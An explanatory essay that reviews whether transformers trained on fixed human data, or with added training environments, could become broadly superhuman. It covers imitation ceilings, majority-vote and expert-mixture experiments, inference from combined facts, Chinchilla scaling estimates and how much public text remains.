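# Whether fixed data and current architectures can yield broadly superhuman AI, and what the answer implies for training environments

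## What the question asks

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as software agents that write code and carry out office tasks. Developers generally build them by training a type of neural network called a transformer on a very large body of text, and then on practice tasks that a program can score. Researchers disagree about whether this method can produce models that surpass the best human experts in most fields. Some expect that more text or more practice tasks would be enough. Others expect that machines will first need a different way to learn.

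Large sums of money depend on the answer. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on practice tasks and the simulated settings they run in. If such tasks are all that current models lack, the pace of progress depends largely on how hard the tasks are to build.

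### How a present system is made

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a short history of the field, reports that the large model Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a second step updates the information at each position.

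Pre-training, the first stage, produces what researchers call a base model. The network reads a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The error is about 4.6 when p is 0.01 and about 0.7 when p is 0.5. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats across the whole body of text. In Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a 2025 interview with two Anthropic researchers, Trenton Bricken points out that this signal is dense because every token yields a correction.

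The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a small example, in which a model with 4 billion weights learns to direct a robot. At the start of each episode, the model receives an instruction, the robot's state and camera images. It then writes out its reasoning, calls a piece of Python code, reads the result and continues. In each round of training it attempts 16 task instances 8 times each, and the algorithm compares attempts at the same instance with one another. If two of the eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the average and the failures 0.25 below, so the weights change to make what the model did in the successes more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals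 the average and those attempts don't change the weights.

Real pipelines are more complicated than this two-step account. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, had recorded agent behaviour in its training data well before reinforcement learning began. The largest model was then trained as separate specialists in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, which were merged by combining their weights.

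After training, developers freeze the weights, so using the model doesn't change them. Anything it learns during a session has to be in the text it is processing, and written-out reasoning and tools both add to that text. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it "cannot directly simulate an arbitrary number of loop iterations", as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) puts it. Writing out its reasoning helps because the model runs the text so far through its layers again for each new token, so a thousand tokens of reasoning give it a thousand passes. To use a tool, the model writes a command, an outside program runs it, and the output is added to the text.

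Four terms need fixed meanings.

- Fixed data is a stock of training text and recordings that does not grow through the model's own trials or through new observation of the world. A copy of the public web made on one particular day is an example.
- A current architecture is a transformer trained by gradient descent, with weights frozen in use, that may write out reasoning and call tools. The largest *K2-Horizon* model is one, with 375 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any given token.
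- An environment is a set of tasks with a starting state, the actions and tools allowed, and a grader. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a software repository with a known bug, together with an operating system and the tools to edit and run the code.
- A grader is the program, model or person that turns an attempt into a score. For the repository, it is a program that runs the test suite and checks that the tests pass.

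Text that models write to train other models is a borderline case of fixed data. If a model rephrases an encyclopaedia article, it adds no observation of the world, so the data still counts as fixed. But if a model writes ten programs and keeps the three that run, the data is no longer fixed, because it now includes the results of a test.

Reinforcement learning falls outside fixed data because every scored attempt adds new information. The question therefore has two versions: what a current architecture could become with the existing human record alone, and what it could become with that record plus training environments.

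### Four meanings of "superhuman"

People use the word for at least four different things, and current models already qualify under some of them.

An AI could be superhuman in speed. *LLMs may find it hard to foom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes a forecast that a large enough model could produce, more or less by reflex, polished text that would take a team of typical people days or weeks. Working faster improves quality when extra time improves the answer, but often it doesn't. For example, a thousand mediocre chemists working at triple speed may not match one excellent chemist.

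Another standard is breadth of knowledge. The same essay notes that no human is as well-read as GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so AI met this standard years ago.

A third sense of "superhuman" is beating every human at one task, as DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero did at chess. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news publication Transformer, recounts that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the engine that grandmasters train against, without studying any human games. AlphaZero could not use what it had learned about chess to do anything else.

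The question here concerns the remaining sense, which is being better than the best human experts in most fields of intellectual work. Exam results are weak evidence for that, because answering set questions from many fields is closer to one task than to the work of those fields. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, near the estimated level of human experts, and OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% in December 2024, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*. By mid-2026 developers had mostly moved to testing new models on long, many-step tasks instead. Ability also remains uneven. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment, reports that general-purpose models can excel in complex settings and still fail at counting objects.

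Broadly superhuman AI is also a higher bar than automation. Sholto Douglas, the other researcher in Patel's interview, claims that today's algorithms could automate white-collar work if developers have enough of the right data. He may be right, but a firm can automate its accounting with a model that is only as good as a competent accountant. Success at automation would therefore not show that AI can surpass the best accountants, mathematicians, historians and engineers.

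### Three claims inside "can yield"

The claim that a current architecture can yield broadly superhuman AI has three parts. The ability must be representable, meaning that some setting of the weights would produce it. It must be learnable, meaning that gradient descent would find that setting, or one as good, from some dataset or set of environments. It must also be feasible, meaning that people could build that dataset or those environments with the money, compute and knowledge available to them.

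Sorting a list of numbers illustrates the difference. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates a four-line sorting program directly into the weights of a small transformer, with no training. For each number, the program counts how many numbers in the list are no larger than it, and that count gives the number's place. In the list 30, 10, 20 the counts are 3, 1 and 2, so an attention layer moves 30 to third place, 10 to first and 20 to second. Because these weights exist and can be inspected, we know that a transformer can represent sorting for lists without repeated numbers.

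Now suppose that someone trains a network of the same size from scratch, using only lists that are already in order. Copying the input and sorting it both give a perfect score on every example, so gradient descent has no push towards the sorting weights. A network that has learned to copy will return 30, 10, 20 unchanged. The ability to sort is representable but not learnable from this stock of data, however many such lists are added. If nobody knew how to sort a list or check that one was sorted, nobody could supply the missing examples, and feasibility would fail too.

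Small transformers can learn to sort accurately when trained on suitable data, but a high score doesn't show which setting of the weights training has found. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) trained small transformers on jumbled lists paired with their sorted versions, and those with two layers averaged 99.8% accuracy. A single layer still reached 99.0%, apparently by a different method. Because the lists used a small alphabet, the network could count how often each symbol occurred and write the symbols out in order, a shortcut that depends on the alphabet staying small. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) describes a similar sorting network that was more than 99% accurate and could be converted into readable code. The code was about 300 lines long and relied on a variety of rules of thumb, and across the tasks in that paper, accuracy fell as sequences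 grew longer.

The same gap appears in less artificial settings. Transformer describes a network trained to give turn-by-turn directions in New York City. Its predictions were nearly flawless, but its internal map of the city was full of impossible routes. By contrast, the article also describes a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal picture of the board and used it to play.

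Transformers may fail to learn some abilities even from plentiful, relevant data. One example is deciding whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd number of ones at certain hidden positions. A transformer can represent the rule, but no single position by itself gives any hint of the answer, so training has no partial solution to improve on. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) presents a theory on which an ordinary transformer can learn this task when all positions count, but not when only a hidden subset does. Its general point is that a transformer may not easily learn a task even when a short program can solve it.

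Training a network on how to solve a problem, as well as on the answers, can improve its accuracy, but someone has to know the solution first. On a harder task, listing symbols by how often they occur, Weiss and colleagues' networks averaged 93.9% accuracy when trained only on questions and answers. In a separate run, the researchers also trained the network to attend to the same positions as their own hand-written solution, and accuracy rose above 99%. Nobody can write out the steps in advance for an ability that no human has, so the training signal has to come from somewhere else, such as a grader that can check whether an attempt succeeded without using a worked solution.

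People seldom dispute that current architectures can represent general reasoning. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 forum post, cites theoretical work showing that a transformer that writes out its steps can in principle reason generally, but notes that this does not show that training on text produces that ability. The post also lists planning puzzles that models failed at the time. An update a few months later added that results from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, should shift opinion significantly towards models being capable of general reasoning.

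Learnability, taken literally, is also a weak condition. A complete record of the work of a being far more capable than any scientist would probably make excellent training data, but no one can write it. The question is therefore mostly about feasibility, which for fixed data means whether the existing human record already contains enough, and for environments means what people can build and grade. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of one task at $200 to $2,000, so $1 billion would buy between half a million and five million tasks, not counting the cost of computing and of the simulated software around the tasks. Whether that is enough depends on how much practice at one task improves performance on others.

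### The main answers

Five positions recur in the debate.

- Human data suffices: what people have already written and recorded holds enough for a larger or better-trained transformer to pass them.
- Environments suffice and are easy to build: practice on many varied tasks produces broad ability, and the tasks need no great care in their design.
- Environments suffice but are hard to build: practice would do it, though only with tasks and graders that take scarce skill and long effort to get right.
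- The learning method itself must change: no feasible amount of data or practice makes up for frozen weights, or for an algorithm that needs so many examples.
- AI will settle the matter by building its successor: current models need only become good enough at AI research to design the learning method that replaces them.

Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast, discussed in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, comes close to the first, although he argued for human-level systems and counted on tools and other improvements besides scale. Bricken thinks data on white-collar jobs is easy enough to collect that automation would follow even if general progress stalled. The start-up Mechanize, whose founding statement appears in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*, likewise set out to build simulated workplaces where agents learn useful abilities. People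 who build environments gave Barber and Denain a less optimistic account, and one called keeping up quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck". The researcher Richard Ngo describes this contrast as one between easy and hard paths.

Those who want a new learning method disagree about what is wrong with the current one. According to Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel thinks lasting learning on the job is necessary and unsolved. Steven Byrnes makes a related argument about frozen weights. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants an architecture that predicts abstract descriptions of the world instead of words or pixels. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, is betting on systems that learn from experience without imitating human data.

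The successor view requires less of current models than any of the other views. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that an AI that surpassed people only at AI research could devise an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a human does, and that this algorithm could then master the remaining fields. Someone can therefore believe that today's architecture will never be broadly superhuman and still expect it to lead quite soon to a system that is.

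## Whether a model can exceed the people whose work it learned from

Pre-training pushes a model to match what people wrote, so it is natural to expect that the model can, at best, imitate the writers very well. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue that this limit is real and that exceeding it requires a different source of data.

### The argument for a ceiling

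Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), accept that imitation has produced models with very wide abilities. They think it can reproduce many human skills to a competent level, but probably can't produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. Their case rests on five premises:

- In mathematics, coding and science, developers have used most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will.
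- New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people now understand, so existing data can't contain them.
- Generating more text by a fixed procedure doesn't help for long, because a strong model soon outgrows whatever the procedure produces.
- Human judges don't remove the limit either, because a model can't discover a strategy that the judges undervalue.
- Longer reasoning doesn't remove it, because a model that learned to think from human text inherits people's mistaken assumptions.

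The last premise addresses the objection that a clever enough model could surpass people by reasoning alone. Silver and Sutton illustrate the premise with the history of physics. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by running experiments and revising their ideas. Silver and Sutton write that without that contact with the world, a model becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

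They want models to learn mainly from experience instead, meaning data that a model generates by acting and observing what happens. Such a model would learn over months or years rather than in short exchanges, and would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. Its scores would come from the measured consequences of its actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and use the user's feedback to adjust how much each signal counts. The model would also learn to predict the effects of its actions, and might reason in a form more efficient than human language.

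Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program for formal proofs. Silver and Sutton believe that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for this approach, so they object more to the data than to the transformer.

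The weak point in the argument is the step from "nobody has written this down" to "the data can't yield it". No library contains the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved, but the definitions and lemmas needed to prove it may all be there. The argument also depends on there being one human level, when a model might surpass some people by being more consistent or better read, without having any new ideas.

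### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) disputes one assumption behind the ceiling by arguing that predicting human text can take much more ability than the writers had. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Someone who picks 53 and 61 can multiply them and write "3233, 53, 61" in a few seconds. A model that has read only 3233 must factor it to predict what comes next. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method could factor their product on an ordinary computer in a useful time.

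Scientific papers are a more important case. Researchers run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model that has read only the methods section has to predict the result. If the paper reports whether a drug shrank tumours in mice, a model with no idea gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, and its error is 0.69. A model that understood the biology well enough to give the true outcome a probability of 0.95 would have an error of 0.05. Training therefore continues to favour better predictions well past the point where the scientists themselves would be guessing.

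Predicting the results section of an honest paper is nearly the same as being right about the world, because the section reports what actually happened. On many other subjects, a perfect predictor would reproduce human mistakes, because the mistakes are in the text. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can play his errors without being equally error-prone. The model would be capable of more accurate answers than it normally gave, and developers would have to find a way to elicit them.

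None of this shows that training produces such a predictor. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one defender of the post agrees with a critic that the lowest possible error on a task reveals little about the error a particular system will reach. He defends the narrower claim that the pressure to improve doesn't stop at the human level.

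That pressure might not be enough, for several reasons. Some tasks, like the earlier puzzle about counting ones at hidden positions, offer no partial progress for gradient descent to build on. In a results section, grammar, units and the field's conventions determine most of the words, so a model can remove most of its error without predicting the outcome. If the same paper appears several times in the training data, memorising the outcome works as well as understanding it. Some outcomes also depend on facts that no text mentions.

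*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a later defence of the same position, claims that learning to predict people is enough in principle to surpass them. It treats whether present architectures, training and data are enough in practice as a separate question. Its original answer to the second question, drafted in early 2025, was that they were not quite enough yet. A later note adds that models have since shown signs of doing novel mathematics and of outperforming human mathematicians in some ways. Those models had almost certainly gone through reinforcement learning too, so their results are weak evidence about prediction alone.

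If this route works, a model will be able to predict outcomes, such as those of experiments or treatments, better than any specialist. The evidence so far doesn't show how much of that ability training produces.

### Averaging out mistakes

Experiments directly support a more modest way to exceed the human level. Equally skilled people often make different mistakes, so taking a vote cancels many of them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, puts canceling this kind of noise first among five ways an imitator could beat the people it imitates.

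Suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority vote of 11 such experts is right about 75% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%, and the accuracy approaches 100% as the number of experts grows.

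The gain from voting depends on the experts making separate errors. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and always give the same answer, their vote is right 60% of the time, and adding a thousand more experts like them wouldn't change that. If they give the same answer on half of all questions and answer independently on the rest, a vote of three is right 62.4% of the time, and adding more experts can't raise that above 80%. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where a misconception is common. If each expert independently has only a 40% chance of being right, a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a large crowd's vote is almost always wrong.

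A language model can hold this kind of vote without anyone designing it to. If 60% of the experts in its training data answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, a well-trained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. By default it then picks an answer at random in those proportions, so it is right exactly as often as an expert picked at random. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that when all the experts answer the same questions in equal shares, a model that matches their mixture and samples from it directly can't beat the best of them.

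A setting called temperature changes this. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 0.1, the more common answer gets about 0.98. As T approaches zero, the model's probability of giving the most common answer approaches 1, which is equivalent to taking a majority vote.

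Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training small transformers, each with 50 million weights, on games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, without being given the rules or shown the board. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The model trained on players up to 1500 didn't surpass those players.

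The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In games between the 1000 model and a weak setting of Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's average chance of winning from 37.8% to about 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. This is consistent with weak players usually choosing reasonable moves and losing through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

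Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed to improve because its training games were too uniform. A player rated 1000 may behave like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't behave like an erratic 2000 player. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices did vary less as the rating limit rose. A simpler possibility is that a network this small, playing without a board, can't get much past 1500 whatever games it trains on.

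The experiment refutes the claim that a model can never outperform everyone it learned from. It is much weaker evidence that a model could surpass the best experts, because the gain disappeared when models learned from stronger players, and even the improved models rated slightly below the weakest Stockfish setting used in the tests. Averaging makes a model steadier than the people it learned from. As Zhang and colleagues say, the experiment gives no evidence that a model could find a solution no human expert could devise.

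### Taking each answer from the right expert

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with facts instead of chess moves. They took the structure of a real database and replaced its names with invented ones, so no model could already know the answers. They then gave simulated experts partly false versions of the database, turned each expert's beliefs into short paragraphs, and trained the small model GPT-2 on them. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This works because, on each question, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer, while the other 80 scatter across many wrong ones.

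In practice, people often share the same misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out. But people tend to write more about subjects they know, and a model can benefit from that even when non-experts share the same false belief. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each averages 70% overall. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text on law and the doctor writes 80% of the text on medicine, a model that matches the mixture is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time in each subject. If both wrote equally about both subjects, the model would score 70%, no better than either of them.

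In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was close to perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more strictly to their own topics.

How well this carries over to the public web probably depends on the subject. People with no medical training write a great deal about diet, for example. Models may have some protection against unreliable sources. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments in which language models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones, after training on other examples that agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the unreliable ones.

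The model in the example beats the lawyer and the doctor overall, but at 82% it is still worse than the lawyer at law. Drawing on the right expert can therefore make a model far broader than any person, as current models already are. But it doesn't make a model better than the best specialist in any one field, which broadly superhuman ability requires.

### Drawing conclusions that nobody has drawn

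To surpass the best specialists, a model must produce correct answers that none of them has given. Combining facts that different people know can sometimes produce such an answer. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the AI researcher Abram Demski describes a series of rising limits. A model trained only on human text can do no better than what people can write in large amounts. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. The next limit is what Demski calls the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from combining things people already know. The "inductive closure" also includes whatever can be inferred from patterns in that knowledge, then everything that follows from those inferences, and so on.

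Demski thinks a model that reached even the deductive closure would surpass all human experts on questions that require expertise. That is plausible, but the closure is enormous. The closure of the standard axioms of mathematics, for example, contains every theorem anyone could ever prove from them, including theorems that might take centuries to find. Whether a model would surpass the experts therefore depends on how much of the closure it can reach.

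Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can make a two-step deduction from facts known to different experts. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a novel, and another knows where that writer was born. Neither alone can say where the novel's author was born, but a model that learned from both might. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on such facts, together with 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly, yet answered only 34% of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Training on more varied wordings of the individual facts raised the score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it passed 60%, since each step then required only recalling a fact.

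Written reasoning clearly helps, but errors accumulate over a long argument. If each step is right 95% of the time, a 20-step argument is sound only 36% of the time, unless something catches the mistakes. Demski doubts, based on his experience, that models close to those he used could reach the deductive closure. They explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any flaw he could find, then made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly outside the textbook. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, they often assumed what they were supposed to prove. He suspects that training models to satisfy users causes much of this. His examples predate the most recent models, and he hadn't tried the category theory questions on models trained to reason at length.

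For induction, Demski cites *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on statements giving the distances from unnamed places to well-known cities. One of the places, "City 50337", was Paris. No single statement revealed this, because each distance fits a circle of places on the map, and the researchers left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres. After about 5,000 examples for each place, the model could often identify which country City 50337 was in and what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning.

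The same method worked on other hidden facts. Models trained on individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. Performance was unreliable, though, and the model failed completely on some functions.

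These results show that a model can learn something its training text implies but never states. They are less informative about discovery, because Paris, biased coins and simple formulas had all appeared in the models' pre-training data. The models matched the new data to ideas they had already learned. Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind must also come up with ideas of its own, and the experiment didn't test that.

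Combination is still the most promising of these routes to new knowledge. It could let a model solve problems that specialists have failed to solve because the pieces of the solution lay in different fields or the argument was too long for anyone to find. But it can't supply a missing observation, and these small studies suggest that learning facts isn't enough for a model to combine them well.

### Why next-token training may be a poor teacher of invention

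Part of the trouble may come from how models learn. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces small tasks that imitate one aspect of creative work, planning in advance what the audience sees only at the end. Its everyday example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers" first and then find a question that leads to it.

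In the simplest task, a hidden family tree links each parent to many children. The model sees examples that list two siblings followed by their parent, and must then produce new examples. The sensible method is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children. But during next-token training, the model has already read both siblings when it predicts the parent, so it can look up which parent they share. This shortcut removes any pressure to learn to choose the parent first.

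The shortcut also makes the second sibling much harder to learn, because the model has to learn which children are siblings instead of which children belong to each parent. With 10 parents who have 100 children each, there are 1,000 parent-child links but about 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so the model needs far more data to reach the same ability.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with a method that trains a transformer to predict the whole answer at once, without showing it the earlier parts. They measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. On a model with 2 billion weights, adding the second method raised that share nearly fivefold on the sibling task and on a related task of finding triangles in a network. Models trained only on the next token failed mostly by repeating examples they had memorised.

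The result is a warning about efficiency, since Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data. They didn't test reinforcement learning or written reasoning. Putting the parent first also makes the sibling task easier to learn, which suggests that text with its planning written out would be better training material than finished work alone. But no ordering helps in the triangle task, because all three links must fit together. On news summaries, the researchers' method increased variety only slightly, and only in larger models. Because the method still uses a transformer, the evidence counts more against one way of training transformers than against the architecture.

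### Questions that existing records can't settle

Even a model that reasoned perfectly would face questions that the human record leaves open. Suppose two theories of a new alloy agree with every published measurement but disagree about its strength at high temperatures. Reasoning from those measurements cannot show which theory is right, so someone has to heat a sample and test it. Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest for questions like this, and their history of physics includes many such cases.

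A model trained on fixed data could still be better than any scientist at noticing that the two theories disagree and at choosing the experiment to decide between them. How much that speeds up research depends on how long the experiments take. Silver and Sutton give the example of a new drug, which needs real-world trials that nobody can complete overnight, however well an AI designed the drug.

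## What scaling can do with a fixed stock of data

A model learns much less than it could from text if it is too small or is trained on too little of it. Researchers have measured how prediction error falls as models get more weights and training text. Their results give a rough estimate of how much a bigger model could still gain from existing text.

### A formula for prediction error

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted one formula to the results:

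L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, meaning the average error per token on text that the model hasn't seen.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens, with the model reading each one once.
- E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure what follows "My sister's name is".
- A/N^a is the extra error from having too few weights.
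- B/D^b is the extra error from having too little text.
- A, B, a and b are constants chosen to fit the measurements.

Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team built to test its conclusions. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size, on a wide range of tests. The two models took about the same computing power to train, but Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text.

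If D is fixed, the term B/D^b is constant, and adding weights shrinks only A/N^a. The loss keeps falling as N grows, but never below E + B/D^b.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since revised) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which is a realistic value for D. With Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849), the data term is 0.072, so the floor is 1.766. A model with 70 billion weights would have a loss of 1.851, or 0.085 above the floor. Halving that gap takes 7.7 times as many weights and, because training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, 7.7 times as much computing power.

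Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later re-estimated the constants. They recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their best fit was E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded b to 0.28, which was enough to distort its predictions. With 15 trillion tokens, the two sets of constants give these losses:

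| Number of weights | Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | Besiroglu and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.851 | 1.930 |
| 700 billion | 1.805 | 1.885 |
| 7 trillion | 1.784 | 1.865 |
| No limit | 1.766 | 1.849 |

With either set of constants, increasing the model from 70 billion weights to infinitely many would reduce the loss by less than 0.09. With the original constants, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 15.7% to 17.1%.

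These figures apply the formula to 30 times more text than any of the original runs used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the computing power of the runs used to fit it. The formula also implies that a shortage of text harms small and large models equally, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm grows with model size. The table therefore probably overstates how much extra weights help when text is scarce.

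### Why the loss doesn't show which skills a model has

An improvement of only 0.09 could come with a large change in ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens require no expertise. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a problem that only a specialist could solve. If a model's probability of giving the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.9, its loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but its overall loss falls by only 0.00045. The standard error on Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of E is 0.03, more than 60 times as large, so a fitted curve can't reveal or predict a change that small.

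The same drop in loss also improves some skills more than others. Xu and colleagues altered the training of a model with 1.4 billion weights and lowered its loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Its score rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but by only 2.2 points on the science test SciQ. It did not improve on two of the eight measures.

*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents the wider dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that models already predict text better than people do, so a lower loss needn't mean progress towards general ability. The sceptic also thinks that the standard tests on which models improve as the loss falls mostly reward memorised facts. The believer answers that scores on many tests have risen steadily with scale, and that no one has given a good reason for progress to stop between mediocre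 and advanced reasoning.

Patel thinks that a model whose loss reached E could automate most intellectual work. That is plausible, because a perfect predictor of scientific papers would have to know how the experiments turn out. But no one knows how many expert skills a model would still lack with a loss 0.03 above E, which is roughly the re-estimated floor for 15 trillion tokens.

### How much text exists

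Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated the supply of public text written by people. Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These figures give around 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the median at 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

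Only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, can be used for training without making the model noticeably worse, but developers can reuse that text. After both adjustments, the effective stock is around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected a single training run to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Many developers train on extra text so that they can use a smaller, cheaper model. If leading developers did this too, the date would come about a year earlier.

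Other sources of data wouldn't delay the shortage by much. Private messages and closed social networks might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens and delay the shortage by a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Images and video aren't plentiful enough to prevent the shortage either. Paying 10 million people to type all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

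According to the formula, training on the remaining text would lower the average loss only slightly. Going from 15 trillion to 400 trillion tokens reduces the floor by 0.044 with the original constants and 0.022 with the re-estimated ones. The remaining text's effect on expert skills depends on what it contains. Much of it is likely to be ordinary web pages, because developers have probably already used most of the textbooks and journals they could get.

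The sceptic in Patel's debate thinks the data shortage is too large to overcome. He estimates that training an AI to write scientific papers reliably would take about 10^35 operations. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that means 580,000 trillion tokens, more than 1,000 times the effective stock. The estimate depends on a rough guess about how loss translates into skill, and it assumes that all of the AI's skill must come from pre-training. Models also trained with reinforcement learning have since shown signs of doing novel mathematics, using far fewer than 10^35 operations.

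Believers in scaling answer this objection by arguing that if a bigger internet would have been enough, then the basic method works, and developers only need to find a substitute for the missing text.

### Reading the same text again

The easiest substitute for new text is to train on the same text for several complete passes, called epochs. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much the extra epochs help. One model with 8.7 billion weights, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

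They also fitted a formula for how much fresh text would be equally useful. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, the equivalent amount is

U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

Training for four epochs is therefore equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 epochs to about 10.5 times as much. More epochs can't raise this above 16 times.

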